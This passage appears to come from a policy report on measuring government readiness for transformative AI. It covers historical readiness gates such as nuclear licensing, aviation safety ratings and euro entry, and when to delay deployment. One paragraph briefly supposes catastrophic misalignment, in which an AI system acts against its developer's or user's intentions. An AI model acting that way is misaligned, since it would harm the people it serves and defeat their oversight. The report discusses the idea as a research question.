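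The strongest argument for this indicator is the NCSC's judgement that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. However, this judgement rests on investigators' experience, not on a comparison of organisations that patched quickly with ones that didn't. Historical studies of technology support the indicator only through the general finding that enforcement matters.

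An organisation that patches quickly can still be careless in other ways. The NCSC says AI can now find, in minutes, weaknesses such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs. A patch may fix neither, and no one can patch a flaw that only the attacker knows about. The NCSC's latest warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), came after two AI models completed the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute has built. The testers had planted no flaw in it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours. A drill in which friendly hackers attack without warning would test both patching and these other weaknesses.

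### Inspectors with skills and access

The best historical evidence that regulators' enforcement capacity matters comes from banking, where strong law enforcement is linked to safer liberalisation, though this link is hard to separate from the effect of wealth. The state electricity commissions had staff but couldn't inspect the holding companies, which shows why legal reach matters too. These cases suggest that AI regulators need both people who can examine a model themselves and a legal right to see it, though this has not been tested.

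The indicator would count a government body's technical specialists for each developer they oversee, and record whether the law lets them see unreleased models, test results and incident records without the developer's consent. Statutes, budgets and staff lists contain most of this information, but there seems to be no comparable count across countries. In 2024 the European Commission planned for its AI Office to have more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited many technical specialists early on, but gained access to models through voluntary agreements. The indicator needs both measures because ranking these two bodies by technical staff alone would give the opposite order from ranking them by legal powers alone.

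Lorica recounts that a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. A regulator with one such team and six developers to examine would need 66 weeks, and by then the developers would probably have replaced the models it examined first. METR's access was also limited. It had agreed that Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A regulator with legal powers might see more than a private organisation like METR, but it would still have to decide how much to publish.

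Staff numbers and legal powers can both be misleading indicators, because a regulator may lose its best people to the companies it oversees, and nobody knows how well its powers work until someone uses them. A simple drill would be to ask a regulator to obtain a named model and answer one technical question about it, and to measure how long that takes.

### Appeals against automated decisions

Robodebt, Horizon and the Dutch benefits scandal support measuring how long an agency takes to correct wrong decisions, as well as what share it corrects. In each case the harm grew while officials delayed, although these are only three cases, with no comparison group. For automated decisions, the time to decide one person's appeal should be measured separately from the time to fix the underlying fault for everyone.

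Some agencies publish how long individual appeals take, but they do not usually report appeals of automated decisions separately. Michigan's unemployment agency resolves first appeals in an average of 24 days and second appeals in 36, according to the Michigan Business Network, faster than the federal targets of 30 and 40 days. Yet between 2013 and 2015, the same agency's computer system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and many of them waited years for compensation. Prompt appeals help only people who know they can appeal and manage to do so. An average for completed appeals also leaves out those still pending, so it can be at its lowest while a backlog is forming.

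Automation can suddenly use up an agency's spare capacity to hear appeals. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a week, 2% of people appeal, and its reviewers can hear 25 appeals a week. If software raises the number of decisions to 10,000 and people appeal at the same rate, 200 appeals arrive each week and the backlog grows by 175. Robodebt increased the number of notices by an even larger factor. Before an agency switches on a new system, an auditor could estimate how many appeals the system would generate and compare this with the number that staff can hear.

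### Paying benefits when millions lose their jobs

If AI puts many people out of work at once, governments will have to get money to them quickly. The United States publishes data on how well its states do this, including during a surge in claims. The main measure is the share of people whose first unemployment payment arrives within 14 or 21 days, depending on the state. The Department of Labor expects states to reach at least 87%.

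Before the pandemic, 44 states paid at least 90% of unemployment claims within three weeks, according to Stateline's *Unemployment Payments Weeks Late in Nearly Every State* (2020). By November 2020 none did, and only North Dakota, Rhode Island and Wyoming still met the 87% standard. South Dakota's rate fell from 98.0% in January to 18.8% in October, the lowest of any state. Kentucky's fell from 92.5% in April to 27.1% in October, even though the state hired an accounting firm to help. Scores before the surge in claims were so uniformly good that they could hardly have shown which states would cope.

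No agency could have kept enough staff in reserve for the surge in unemployment claims in spring 2020. From March to May, six states that GAO studied received between 11 and 26 times as many regular claims as in the same months of 2019. Florida increased its staff by 93%, which was still far too little. Minnesota calculated that the federal staffing formula would have given it about 4,000 staff, which it considered impractical.

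But the funding system had also removed spare capacity that states once had. Federal money for running unemployment offices depends partly on the number of claims, so it fell by about 21% between 2010 and 2019, from $3.2 billion to $2.5 billion, as unemployment declined. States cut staff accordingly, which was sensible budgeting at the time but left them with little in reserve for a downturn. A government assessing its readiness for AI could check whether any of its own agencies are funded this way.

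Newer computer systems helped somewhat. States that had modernised theirs began paying extended benefits 15 days earlier on average than states that hadn't, and benefits for the self-employed 8 days earlier. However, results differed even between two modernised states. By autumn Wyoming met the standard, while Michigan paid only 38.3% of claims on time. Claims had risen about 21-fold in Michigan and 11-fold in Wyoming, so the difference may be due more to the increase in claims than to the agencies.

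Recovery was slow, as the queue example would suggest. *Building Resilience* (2025) reports that states made 61.2% of first payments on time in fiscal year 2022 and 69.1% in 2023. The national average for 2025 was about 83%, according to Citizen Portal's *Delaware labor officials say backlog fell to about 1,999*. In North Carolina, 28% of first payments between July 2024 and November 2025 were late, according to the Office of the State Auditor's *Division of Employment Security First Unemployment Benefit Payment Follow-Up*. Many states would probably enter the next surge in worse condition than they entered the last one.

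Payment speed needs to appear alongside accuracy and the share of unemployed people who receive benefits. An agency can pay quickly by not checking claims. *COVID-19*, an audit by the Department of Labor's inspector general, found that six states paid 70% of initial claims within 21 days between April 2020 and September 2021. During the emergency, the department let states reassign the staff who measured accuracy to processing claims, so nobody knows how many of those payments were wrong. Fast payment also attracted fraud, and states then slowed down to check claims more closely. Michigan now pays 89% of first claims on time, but 21% of its spending is improper, against a limit of 10%. An agency can also look punctual because few people qualify. NELP, an American workers' rights group, found that the number of people receiving benefits fell in Ohio, Illinois and Missouri between 2025 and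 2026, although hiring had slowed.

How much delay people can stand depends on their savings and their chances of finding other work. Manning and colleagues rate workers' capacity to adapt in 356 occupations by combining savings, age, local population density, and how easily skills transfer to growing occupations. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, 26.5 million have above-average capacity to adapt and 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter. Most of those 6.1 million do clerical or administrative work, and about 86% are women.

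If all 6.1 million lost their jobs evenly over a year, which is an extreme assumption, they would file about 117,000 claims a week on top of the usual number, which was 282,000 just before the pandemic surge. That would raise the total by roughly 40%. The total would still be far below the 6.9 million claims filed in the worst week of 2020, but an agency that could not process 40% more claims than usual would fall further behind every week. Delay would also hurt these workers more than most. An economist told Stateline that people earning under $35,000 a year can typically manage for less than a month without help. In Ohio, nearly half of first payments during the pandemic took more than 70 days, according to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee.

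The Brookings index is probably least reliable when AI affects many related occupations at once, which is the situation that matters most here. Its evidence comes mainly from local job losses, after which people could move into related occupations. The researchers say that when many related occupations are affected, the number of jobs available may matter more than a worker's savings or skills. The index also gives each occupation a single score, although a young software developer in San Francisco and an older one in a small town have very different prospects. It is more useful for deciding where to expect hardship than for judging whether a government is ready.

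### Checks on companies and governments

Someone has to be able to stop or reverse the decisions of those who control powerful AI, whether they run companies or governments. The Nazis' use of German radio is the main historical reason to watch whether anyone can, but the case for this indicator rests mostly on reasoning rather than historical evidence.

One indicator would be how often an independent body has overruled a company or minister on an important decision, and whether the decision then changed. This would be a better measure than the body's formal powers, which are easy to list. Court rulings, published reviews and whistleblower cases could supply the data, but nobody seems to collect them in a form that allows comparison.

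One recent dispute shows what such a record might contain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR see private data and publish this disagreement. This limits what the company can say without being contradicted, but METR had no power to make the company act differently.

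California law forbids developers from punishing employees who report safety risks. Each violation of the law can cost up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Officials may therefore learn of a danger that voters and journalists don't know about. This helps if the officials are willing to act, but it does little to restrain a government that is misusing AI itself.

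A low number of overruled decisions may mean that the overseers are weak or that the decisions were good. The aftermath of a serious disagreement is more informative, including whether the people who objected kept their jobs. Drills are of little use here, because a leader who obeys a pretend court order may still defy a real one.

### Where data are missing

| Indicator | Latest available figure | Basis in history | State of the data |
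|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect and report AI incidents | 19 of 36 documented failures set off no alert | Individual cases | Lacking: most records give no date for the start of the harm |
| Time to patch known flaws | No comparable national figure | Mostly reasoned | Lacking: attack reports exist, but they don't measure patching |
| Regulators' technical staff and access | No comparable count | Moderate for enforcement, none for technical staff | Lacking: the information exists but is scattered |
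| Time to appeal and correct automated decisions | 24 days for a first benefit appeal in Michigan, automated or not | Three scandals | Lacking for automated decisions |
| Speed of income support in a surge | About 83% of first US payments on time in 2025 | A real surge in 2020, though not one caused by technology | Available for the US, but weak on accuracy during the surge |
| Working checks on those who control AI | No agreed measure | One strong case, otherwise reasoned | Lacking |

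## Has any technology been made to wait until institutions were ready?

A government could use indicators like these only to find its weak points, or it could forbid a technology until its institutions met a stated standard, which would be a readiness gate. Such gates exist for nuclear plants, foreign airlines and countries joining the euro. They have held back particular countries or companies, but none made the whole world wait for a new technology. Others had been using nuclear power and aviation for a long time when those gates held anyone back.

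### Advice on a first reactor

In 2007, the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced its "Milestones approach", a detailed checklist for countries considering their first nuclear power plant. The latest version, *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024), divides the work into three phases, which together usually take 10 to 15 years. A country should be ready to decide whether it wants nuclear power by the end of the first phase, to negotiate a contract for a plant by the end of the second, and to operate the plant by the end of the third.

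Each phase covers the same 19 issues, including nuclear law, the regulator, staff training, the electricity grid, emergency plans and radioactive waste. The IAEA assumes that the country already has a stable political, economic and social environment, which may be the hardest condition to meet.

A government can ask the IAEA to review its progress. The government first assesses itself on all 19 issues, and then a team of IAEA staff and foreign experts visits for about a week to question officials. A team that visited Estonia in 2023 made six recommendations, including one to decide where in government the future nuclear regulator should sit so that it would be independent. The IAEA warned readers in its *Mission Report on the Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* (2024) not to take the findings as an endorsement of Estonia's preparations or a certification of its work.

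Governments may ignore the IAEA's advice, and they can ask the agency not to publish it. The *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* page lists 25 countries that have hosted reviews, but published reports for only 16 of them.

Uzbekistan is a recent example of how little the IAEA can require. Under its guidance, a country's regulator should be able to carry out all its licensing and inspection duties by the time the country negotiates a contract. Nuclear Engineering International reports that builders poured the first concrete for a small Uzbek reactor in June 2026, at a ceremony that the head of the IAEA attended. A review team that began work on 22 June, according to Interfax, found significant progress since 2021 but said the country still had to strengthen its regulator and finish its feasibility studies.

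Reactor vendors could make a good review a condition of sale, but they have little reason to when they want the contract. The IAEA isn't a neutral judge either, since its founding statute requires it to seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy.

### Barakah's idle reactor

A country's nuclear regulator can forbid an operator from starting a reactor, while the IAEA can only advise against it. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) hired the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four reactors at Barakah, in Abu Dhabi. MEES (2019) reports that the UAE originally planned to start one a year from 2017. Before the first could start, the UAE's nuclear regulator had to license the operator, Nawah, a new company that KEPCO and a state corporation owned jointly.

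In May 2017 the state corporation postponed the start by a year because Nawah wasn't ready. In September the energy minister promised that the reactor would be running in 2018. In January 2018 the head of the regulator, Christer Viktorsson, told reporters that the reactor was almost ready but Nawah was not, and that he couldn't say when it would be. "The organizational aspect is more important than the technical aspect," he said, according to Arab News' *UAE nuclear plant operator not ready to get license yet* (2018).

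Builders finished the UAE's Barakah 1 reactor in March 2018 (World Nuclear News, *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*). Two months later its operator, Nawah, reviewed its own readiness and postponed fuel loading to late 2019 or early 2020. An IAEA team that visited in 2018 also advised Nawah to complete its preparations. Carvalho and Eltahir (2019), in *UAE's nuclear regulator close to issuing licence for Barakah plant*, attributed several of the delays to problems training enough local staff. In November 2019, the regulator was still waiting for key staff to spend more time observing KEPCO's first reactor of the same design, in South Korea.

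The regulator issued the licence in February 2020, 23 months after the reactor was finished. A reactor of that size, running 90% of the time, would have generated about 21 billion kilowatt-hours in that time. Staffing may not explain the entire delay, because builders had also found voids in the concrete of some of the plant's containment buildings.

The regulator contradicted a minister in public and didn't give way, even though the same state ran the regulator and owned most of the project. The UAE could wait because it had money and gas-fired power stations. Nawah could also solve the problem itself by training people and hiring experienced ones from abroad.

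### A county that wouldn't plan

The owner of Shoreham, a nuclear plant on Long Island in New York, couldn't meet the emergency planning requirements for a license by itself. In 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania left officials confused about whether to evacuate the people nearby. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, responded in August 1980 with a rule that it would license a plant only if it found "reasonable assurance" that adequate measures to protect the public "can and will be taken" in an emergency. Plant owners had to work with state and local authorities on a plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) advised the NRC on these plans, normally checking them against 196 criteria.

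However, the NRC had no power to make states or counties take part, according to its official history. Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, refused because its officials believed nobody could evacuate Long Island. The state supported the county, and in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the refusal was lawful, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of* (1987).

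Congress had allowed a plant's owner to write the emergency plan, so the Long Island Lighting Company wrote one. The GAO's *Emergency Planning* (1986) reports that only 109 of the 196 criteria could apply without the state and county taking part, and that the first review of the plan still found 34 inadequacies. It also reports that a state court held that the company had no legal authority to direct traffic or set off sirens.

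In February 1986 FEMA held an exercise in which federal officials played the parts of the missing state and county officials. FEMA found five deficiencies, such as delays in sending out bus drivers, and agreed that these would normally have led it to find preparations inadequate. But it had decided in advance not to give a verdict. FEMA's regional director wanted to add a statement that FEMA could not give reasonable assurance of public safety without state and local participation. The regional director resigned after his superior had the statement deleted.

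The NRC then changed its approach, through a 1986 ruling on Shoreham and a general rule the following year. Under what became known as the "realism doctrine", it would assume that officials who had refused to plan would do their best in a real accident and would generally follow the company's plan. Opponents could rebut the second assumption, for example by offering a workable plan of their own. The First Circuit upheld the rule in *The Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States of America* (1988), reasoning from common sense that officials facing an accident were unlikely to ignore the only plan available.

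The court was probably right that officials would have tried to help. But willing officials can cause confusion if they have not prepared, as happened at Three Mile Island. The new rule also let the NRC assume much of what it was supposed to check. The judges considered only whether the rule was reasonable in general, not whether New York had the people and equipment to carry out the company's plan.

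In April 1989 the NRC voted 4 to 0 to give Shoreham a full licence, the first in the country based on an emergency plan written by the plant's owner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. By then the company had agreed to sell the $5.5 billion plant to the state for $1 in return for a decade of higher electricity rates. Shoreham closed permanently that June without ever operating commercially, according to the World Nuclear Association. The state had stepped up its efforts to close the plant after the NRC loosened its rule, the Los Angeles Times reported in *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. New York was still able to stop the plant by agreeing to buy it, even though the rule no longer blocked the licence.

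The loosened rule mattered more at Seabrook, a New Hampshire plant whose ten-mile emergency planning zone extended into Massachusetts. Massachusetts also refused to take part in the planning, but the NRC licensed the plant in 1990 and it began operating.

It is hard to say whether the NRC should have held firm. A rule that requires a county's cooperation gives the county a veto, which it may use because evacuation is impossible or because it doesn't want the plant. The NRC could have tried to tell these reasons apart by judging for itself whether the roads could carry everyone out in time. But good roads would not have been enough without police to direct traffic.

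### Rating other countries' inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run a gate for institutional readiness for more than 30 years. In January 1990, a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The FAA set up its assessment programme in August 1992. *International Aviation Safety Assessments (IASA) Program* explains that the FAA judges whether a country can supervise its airlines to international standards, not whether each airline is safe. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets those standards.

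When a foreign airline applies to fly to the United States, the Department of Transportation asks the FAA about the authority that supervises the airline. FAA staff normally visit that authority to assess it. The FAA puts a country in Category 1 if it meets the standards, and in Category 2 if its laws fall short or its authority lacks, for example, technical expertise, trained staff or proper inspection procedures. The FAA has published its ratings since 1994.

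Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. U.S. airlines also can't put their own flight codes on those airlines' flights. After Mexico's downgrade in 2021, Delta had to take its code off flights run by its partner Aeroméxico.

Most downgraded countries that care about the American market have eventually recovered, though some took much longer than others:

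| Country | Moved to Category 2 | Back in Category 1 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | August 2001 | December 2001 | 4 months |
| Philippines | January 2008 | April 2014 | Over 6 years |
| India | January 2014 | April 2015 | 14 months |
| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 | Over 9 years |
| Mexico | May 2021 | September 2023 | 28 months |

India regained its Category 1 rating after hiring more full-time flight inspectors and making other changes. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, Costa Rica had been in Category 1 since 1996 when the FAA reassessed it in October 2018. It lost the rating the following year. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), which lists ratings as of that April, shows Costa Rica back in Category 1, and Bangladesh and a group of eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

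The FAA has downgraded close allies, including South Korea and Israel, so diplomacy doesn't seem to have decided every case. Downgrades may have been easier to impose because the penalty was mild. Blocking new routes mainly hurt Mexican airlines and their American partners, whereas grounding every Mexican airliner would have stranded passengers and started a trade dispute.

Evidence that the ratings prevent crashes is much weaker. Airlines that pass a separate audit by IATA, their trade association, have fewer accidents than others. But that audit examines airlines rather than governments, and careful airlines may be more likely to apply for it. A simple comparison of ratings with accident rates would also be confounded by wealth, since richer countries fly newer aircraft.

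Accidents are also too rare to test a single country's rating. Suppose a country's airlines make 200,000 flights a year and have one serious accident per million flights. They have a 37% chance of going five years without one. If poor supervision doubled the accident rate, the chance would still be 14%. Five safe years are therefore weak evidence that a country deserves Category 1, and a researcher would have to combine data from many countries to find a difference in accident rates.

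The FAA's gate covers only one source of danger, and a regulator that is strict with foreign authorities can still miss a serious fault at a manufacturer in its own country. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which were both in Category 1. The crashes killed 346 people and were caused partly by a flaw in a design that the FAA itself had approved.

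### Exceptions for the euro

The euro's entry rules are a useful test of numerical criteria, although the euro is a currency rather than a technology. The Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, set several conditions for joining. A country's inflation could be at most 1.5 percentage points above that of the three best-performing members of the European Union (EU). Its long-term interest rates had to be close to theirs, and its exchange rate had to be stable for two years. The government's deficit was to be no more than 3% of national income and its debt no more than 60%.

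Researchers who looked for financial thresholds got widely varying answers, but the treaty's negotiators didn't wait for such research. The debt limit was close to the European average at the time, and the two limits fit together if the economy grows by 5% a year in money terms:

deficit that keeps the debt ratio steady ≈ growth × debt ratio = 5% × 60% = 3%

If a country's economy grows at only 3% and it keeps its deficit at the permitted 3%, its debt will rise towards 100% of national income. The limits were therefore based on faster growth than much of Europe later achieved.

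Officials at the European Commission and the central bank assess each candidate for the euro, but EU governments make the decision. The treaty gives them some discretion, since it accepts debt above 60% of national income if the debt is falling fast enough. In May 1998 they admitted 11 countries, including Belgium and Italy, whose debts were both over 120%. Leaving out two founding members of the EU would have caused a political crisis.

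Governments also managed their figures to pass. In 1997, France Télécom paid the French government nearly 0.5% of national income to take over future pensions, and France ended the year with a deficit of 3.0%. Italy levied a temporary "tax for Europe" and later refunded part of it. Both measures reduced the deficit in the year that counted but did little for long-run public finances, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

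Greece failed the euro's entry tests in 1998, but its partners approved it in June 2000 and it joined in January 2001. They based the decision on 1999, for which Greece had reported a deficit of under 2% of GDP. In 2004 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, raised that figure to 3.4%, above the 3% limit. Greece stayed in because the treaty has no procedure for expelling a country from the euro. The larger deception came in spring 2009, when the government forecast a deficit of 3.7% for that year. In October a new government put it at about 12.5%, and Eurostat eventually settled on more than 15%.

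Smaller countries had less leeway. Lithuania was refused entry to the euro in 2006 because its inflation was 2.7% and the limit was 2.6%, although its public debt was less than a fifth of national income. Two of the three countries used to calculate that limit, Sweden and Poland, didn't use the euro. Lithuania had to wait until 2015 to join.

The Maastricht criteria would not have been a good measure of readiness even with honest figures. In 2007 Ireland and Spain had budget surpluses and less public debt, relative to national income, than Germany. Both needed European help within five years, mainly because of bank lending to property buyers and developers, which the criteria did not measure.

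### Why some rules held

| Gate | Who set the criteria | Who judged | Cost of failing | Did the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Milestones | IAEA | IAEA staff and foreign experts | Nothing directly | It is only advice |
| Barakah licence | UAE law and regulator, drawing on IAEA standards | UAE regulator | A finished reactor idle for almost two years | Yes |
| Shoreham licence | Congress and the NRC | NRC, advised by FEMA | A $5.5 billion plant could not open | No, the NRC loosened it |
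| US aviation ratings | ICAO | FAA | No new US flights or code-sharing | Largely, even for allies |
| Euro entry | EU governments, by treaty | EU governments, advised by officials | Exclusion from the euro | For some countries but not others |

The Barakah licence and the aviation ratings worked best as tests of readiness. In both cases, the judge was separate from the applicant and controlled something the applicant badly wanted, which the applicant could still get later by correcting its faults. The IAEA has nothing to withhold, and the governments that judged euro candidates were their political partners and had their own reasons to admit them.

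Shoreham is harder to explain, because the NRC was separate from the company and the licence was worth billions. But however well the company trained its own staff, it couldn't make the county government cooperate, so its only hope was to get the rule changed. It had also spent heavily by the time the NRC introduced its emergency-planning rule in 1980, because construction had begun in 1972. A regulator faces much less pressure if it raises such questions before construction.

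A readiness requirement is also more useful if the body that grants approval can withdraw it. The FAA can downgrade a country that has let its inspectors go, which gives every country in Category 1 a reason to keep them. Once a country has adopted the euro, its partners can criticise or fine it but can't revoke its membership.

Five hand-picked cases can't establish a general pattern. They are well known partly because something dramatic happened in them, and a gate that quietly stopped a project early would have left much less of a record. The features that the durable rules share may also be a coincidence. Barakah's regulator, for example, could have held firm because the UAE was rich. A rule can also last without doing much good. Barakah has run without a serious accident, but so have most reactors, including many whose operators faced less demanding checks.

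The nuclear and aviation regulators also had the advantage of writing their criteria after decades of operation and several accidents, so they had a fair idea of what an unready institution looked like.

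## When is it better to wait for readiness than to learn by deploying?

Governments don't have the decades of experience with transformative AI that regulators had with nuclear technology and aviation, and no country will gain that experience if they all wait for it. Each government therefore has to weigh the harm early deployment might do against the benefits and lessons it would bring.

### A simple decision rule

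Suppose deployment brings a gain B if institutions are ready and a loss H if they aren't, while holding back brings neither. If p is the probability that institutions are ready, the expected gain is pB and the expected loss is (1 − p)H. Deploying is worthwhile if the gain is larger, which means:

p > H / (B + H)

If H is four times B, p has to be above 0.8. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

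A readiness test is useful if it can move p across that line. Imagine 100 institutions, 50 of them ready, and two tests. In both tests, 80% of the ready institutions pass. Of the unready ones, 30% pass the first test and 10% pass the second.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Ready institutions that pass | 40 | 40 |
| Unready institutions that pass | 15 | 5 |
| Probability that an institution that passes is ready | 0.73 | 0.89 |
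| Total result of deploying wherever institutions pass | Loss of 20B | Gain of 20B |

A government that relied on the first test would do worse than one that never deployed. The second test cuts false passes to 10%, which turns the loss into a gain, although it still holds back ten institutions that were ready.

With these stakes, the false-pass rate has to be below 20% if half of institutions are ready to begin with, and below 5% if only one in five is. Nobody has measured this rate for any AI readiness indicator. For comparison, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache's 1998 model missed more than a third of banking crises.

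### What a year's delay can buy

The rule leaves out any losses from holding back. If those losses equal C, perhaps in lives that a new medical system would have saved, the threshold falls to (H − C) / (B + H). When C is half of B, the threshold is 0.7 and even the first test is good enough.

The rule also leaves out what people might learn in the meantime and whether they can undo the harm. Suppose a government is 90% sure that its institutions are ready, H is again four times B, and a year's delay would reduce the gain by a fifth.

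| Choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.50B |
| Wait a year, find out for certain, and deploy only if ready | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72B |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, and deploy anyway | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.32B |
| Deploy now, and stop after a tenth of the harm if unready | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.86B |

Waiting is better if the harm is permanent and a year of study would settle the question, even though the simple rule favours deploying now because 0.9 is above 0.8. Economists call the benefit of waiting to learn more its option value. This benefit disappears if people can only learn by using the technology, and it matters much less if they can stop in time.

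### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which waiting brings information. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

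Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every quiet year makes it less likely. In their numerical example, the initial probability is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability then falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch when:

extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × lasting loss if stuck

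At first, the chance of a disaster is 1% (20% × 5%) and the chance of being stuck is 50%, so the combined chance is 0.5%. Even in the least harmful sector, being stuck would cost about 50 times the sector's yearly output, so the expected loss is about a quarter of a year's output. The new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so no sector should switch yet.

If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the equation implies that the least harmful sector should switch after about 18 years and the last sector after about 40. If it improves 1.8 points faster, the first sector should switch after about 9 years, but the last should wait almost 60. Faster progress delays full adoption because it increases the damage a disaster would do, and because a short delay sacrifices little when the benefits will keep growing for a long time.

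Companies would adopt the technology too early, since they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a "regulatory sandbox" would improve on this outcome. Sectors where the technology can do little damage would be free to adopt it, and the others would have to wait until a set date.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that early use might teach more and could justify experiments in a few sectors. They also assume that a disaster would do more damage than the technology does good. If the damage would be smaller than the benefit, they find that faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

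The model also treats a disaster, if one is coming, as equally likely to arrive in any year, so each year without one is reassuring. That reassurance would have been a mistake with financial liberalisation, whose dangers took years to appear.

Institutions do not become more capable over time in the model, so it supports waiting for information but not waiting for readiness. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) explains how to add readiness as a reason to wait, by letting a dangerous technology become safer as governments write rules and researchers find remedies. But a government gets this benefit only if it uses the delay to prepare, for example by training inspectors.

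### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In April 1979, days after the Three Mile Island accident, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the opposite argument in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979). He objected to banning any activity that its supporters couldn't prove safe in advance. People learn from mistakes, he argued, so a rule against mistakes also prevents the learning that makes a technology safer. The steam engine would have failed such a test. Early models are seldom reliable, and engineers can't learn from models that were never built.

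Wildavsky called preventing harm in advance "anticipation" and recovering from it "resilience". He wanted society to balance the two by guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they came. His 1988 book *Searching for Safety* leaned further towards resilience. Reviewing it in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist Short (1990) says the book recommends anticipation only when people can both predict a change and know what to do about it.

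The book also argues that a system stays safe because its parts take risks and some of them fail. Short points out that this works only if the failures stay separate, and in a tightly connected system one failure can cause others. He also criticises Wildavsky for adding up benefits and harms with little regard for who gets which. For example, the families in Pittsburgh were not helped when Seattle's children's hospital learned from Pittsburgh's mistakes.

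A society needs some readiness before it can learn by deploying, because resilience depends on resources. *Risk and Safety* (Wildavsky and Wildavsky) lists organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth and communication among them. The Post Office, for example, had years of errors in its Horizon software to learn from but kept prosecuting people.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, because organisations need time to change how they work. They want governments to invest in resilience, for example through early-warning systems, incident reporting and more technical expertise. They oppose limiting who can have powerful AI, partly because limits would deprive defenders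 of the models they need to find flaws in their own software.

The follow-up essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives a historical example of the benefits that restrictions can block. The US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, but later backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Delay can also lead to deaths. If Stanford's children's hospital correctly estimated the deaths its ordering system prevented, each month of delay would have meant about two more.

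Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the decision rule. They argue that nobody can give a meaningful probability for AI risks, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to write 0.8 into a law. However, a minister who deploys a system is betting that institutions are ready, even if nobody states the odds. The rule at least shows how confident the minister would need to be.

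Another part of their argument may support waiting. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that research could show whether the risk is real at all. In the same way, further measurements settled whether an asteroid with an estimated 2% chance of hitting the Earth would do so. Waiting is most valuable when research can settle the question. If researchers can study misalignment without wide deployment, and the harm would be permanent, that favours delay.

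### Are early harms small and informative?

Learning by deploying does little damage if the first harms are small, appear soon and have a traceable cause. Electrical fires in textile mills nearly met these conditions, since each fire damaged one mill and the insurers' inspectors could find the bad wiring. The deaths in Pittsburgh were far more serious, but they were confined to one hospital, and its doctors noticed them.

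Deploying was a much poorer way to learn in other cases. Banking crises after liberalisation were large and came late, and German radio became far more dangerous once the Nazis controlled it. A small trial in the first year would probably have looked fine in both cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually tell what went wrong and whom to blame, but researchers still disagree about what harm social media does. A single policy for all AI therefore makes little sense. A tool that reads X-rays is a much better candidate for trial and error than a chatbot that millions of people confide in, because doctors later learn which patients were ill.

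They also accept that regulators might act too late if AI spread very quickly into important tasks. They note in their 2026 essay that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change. The slow spread of AI through ordinary businesses therefore gives little protection against misuse.

### Keeping control while learning

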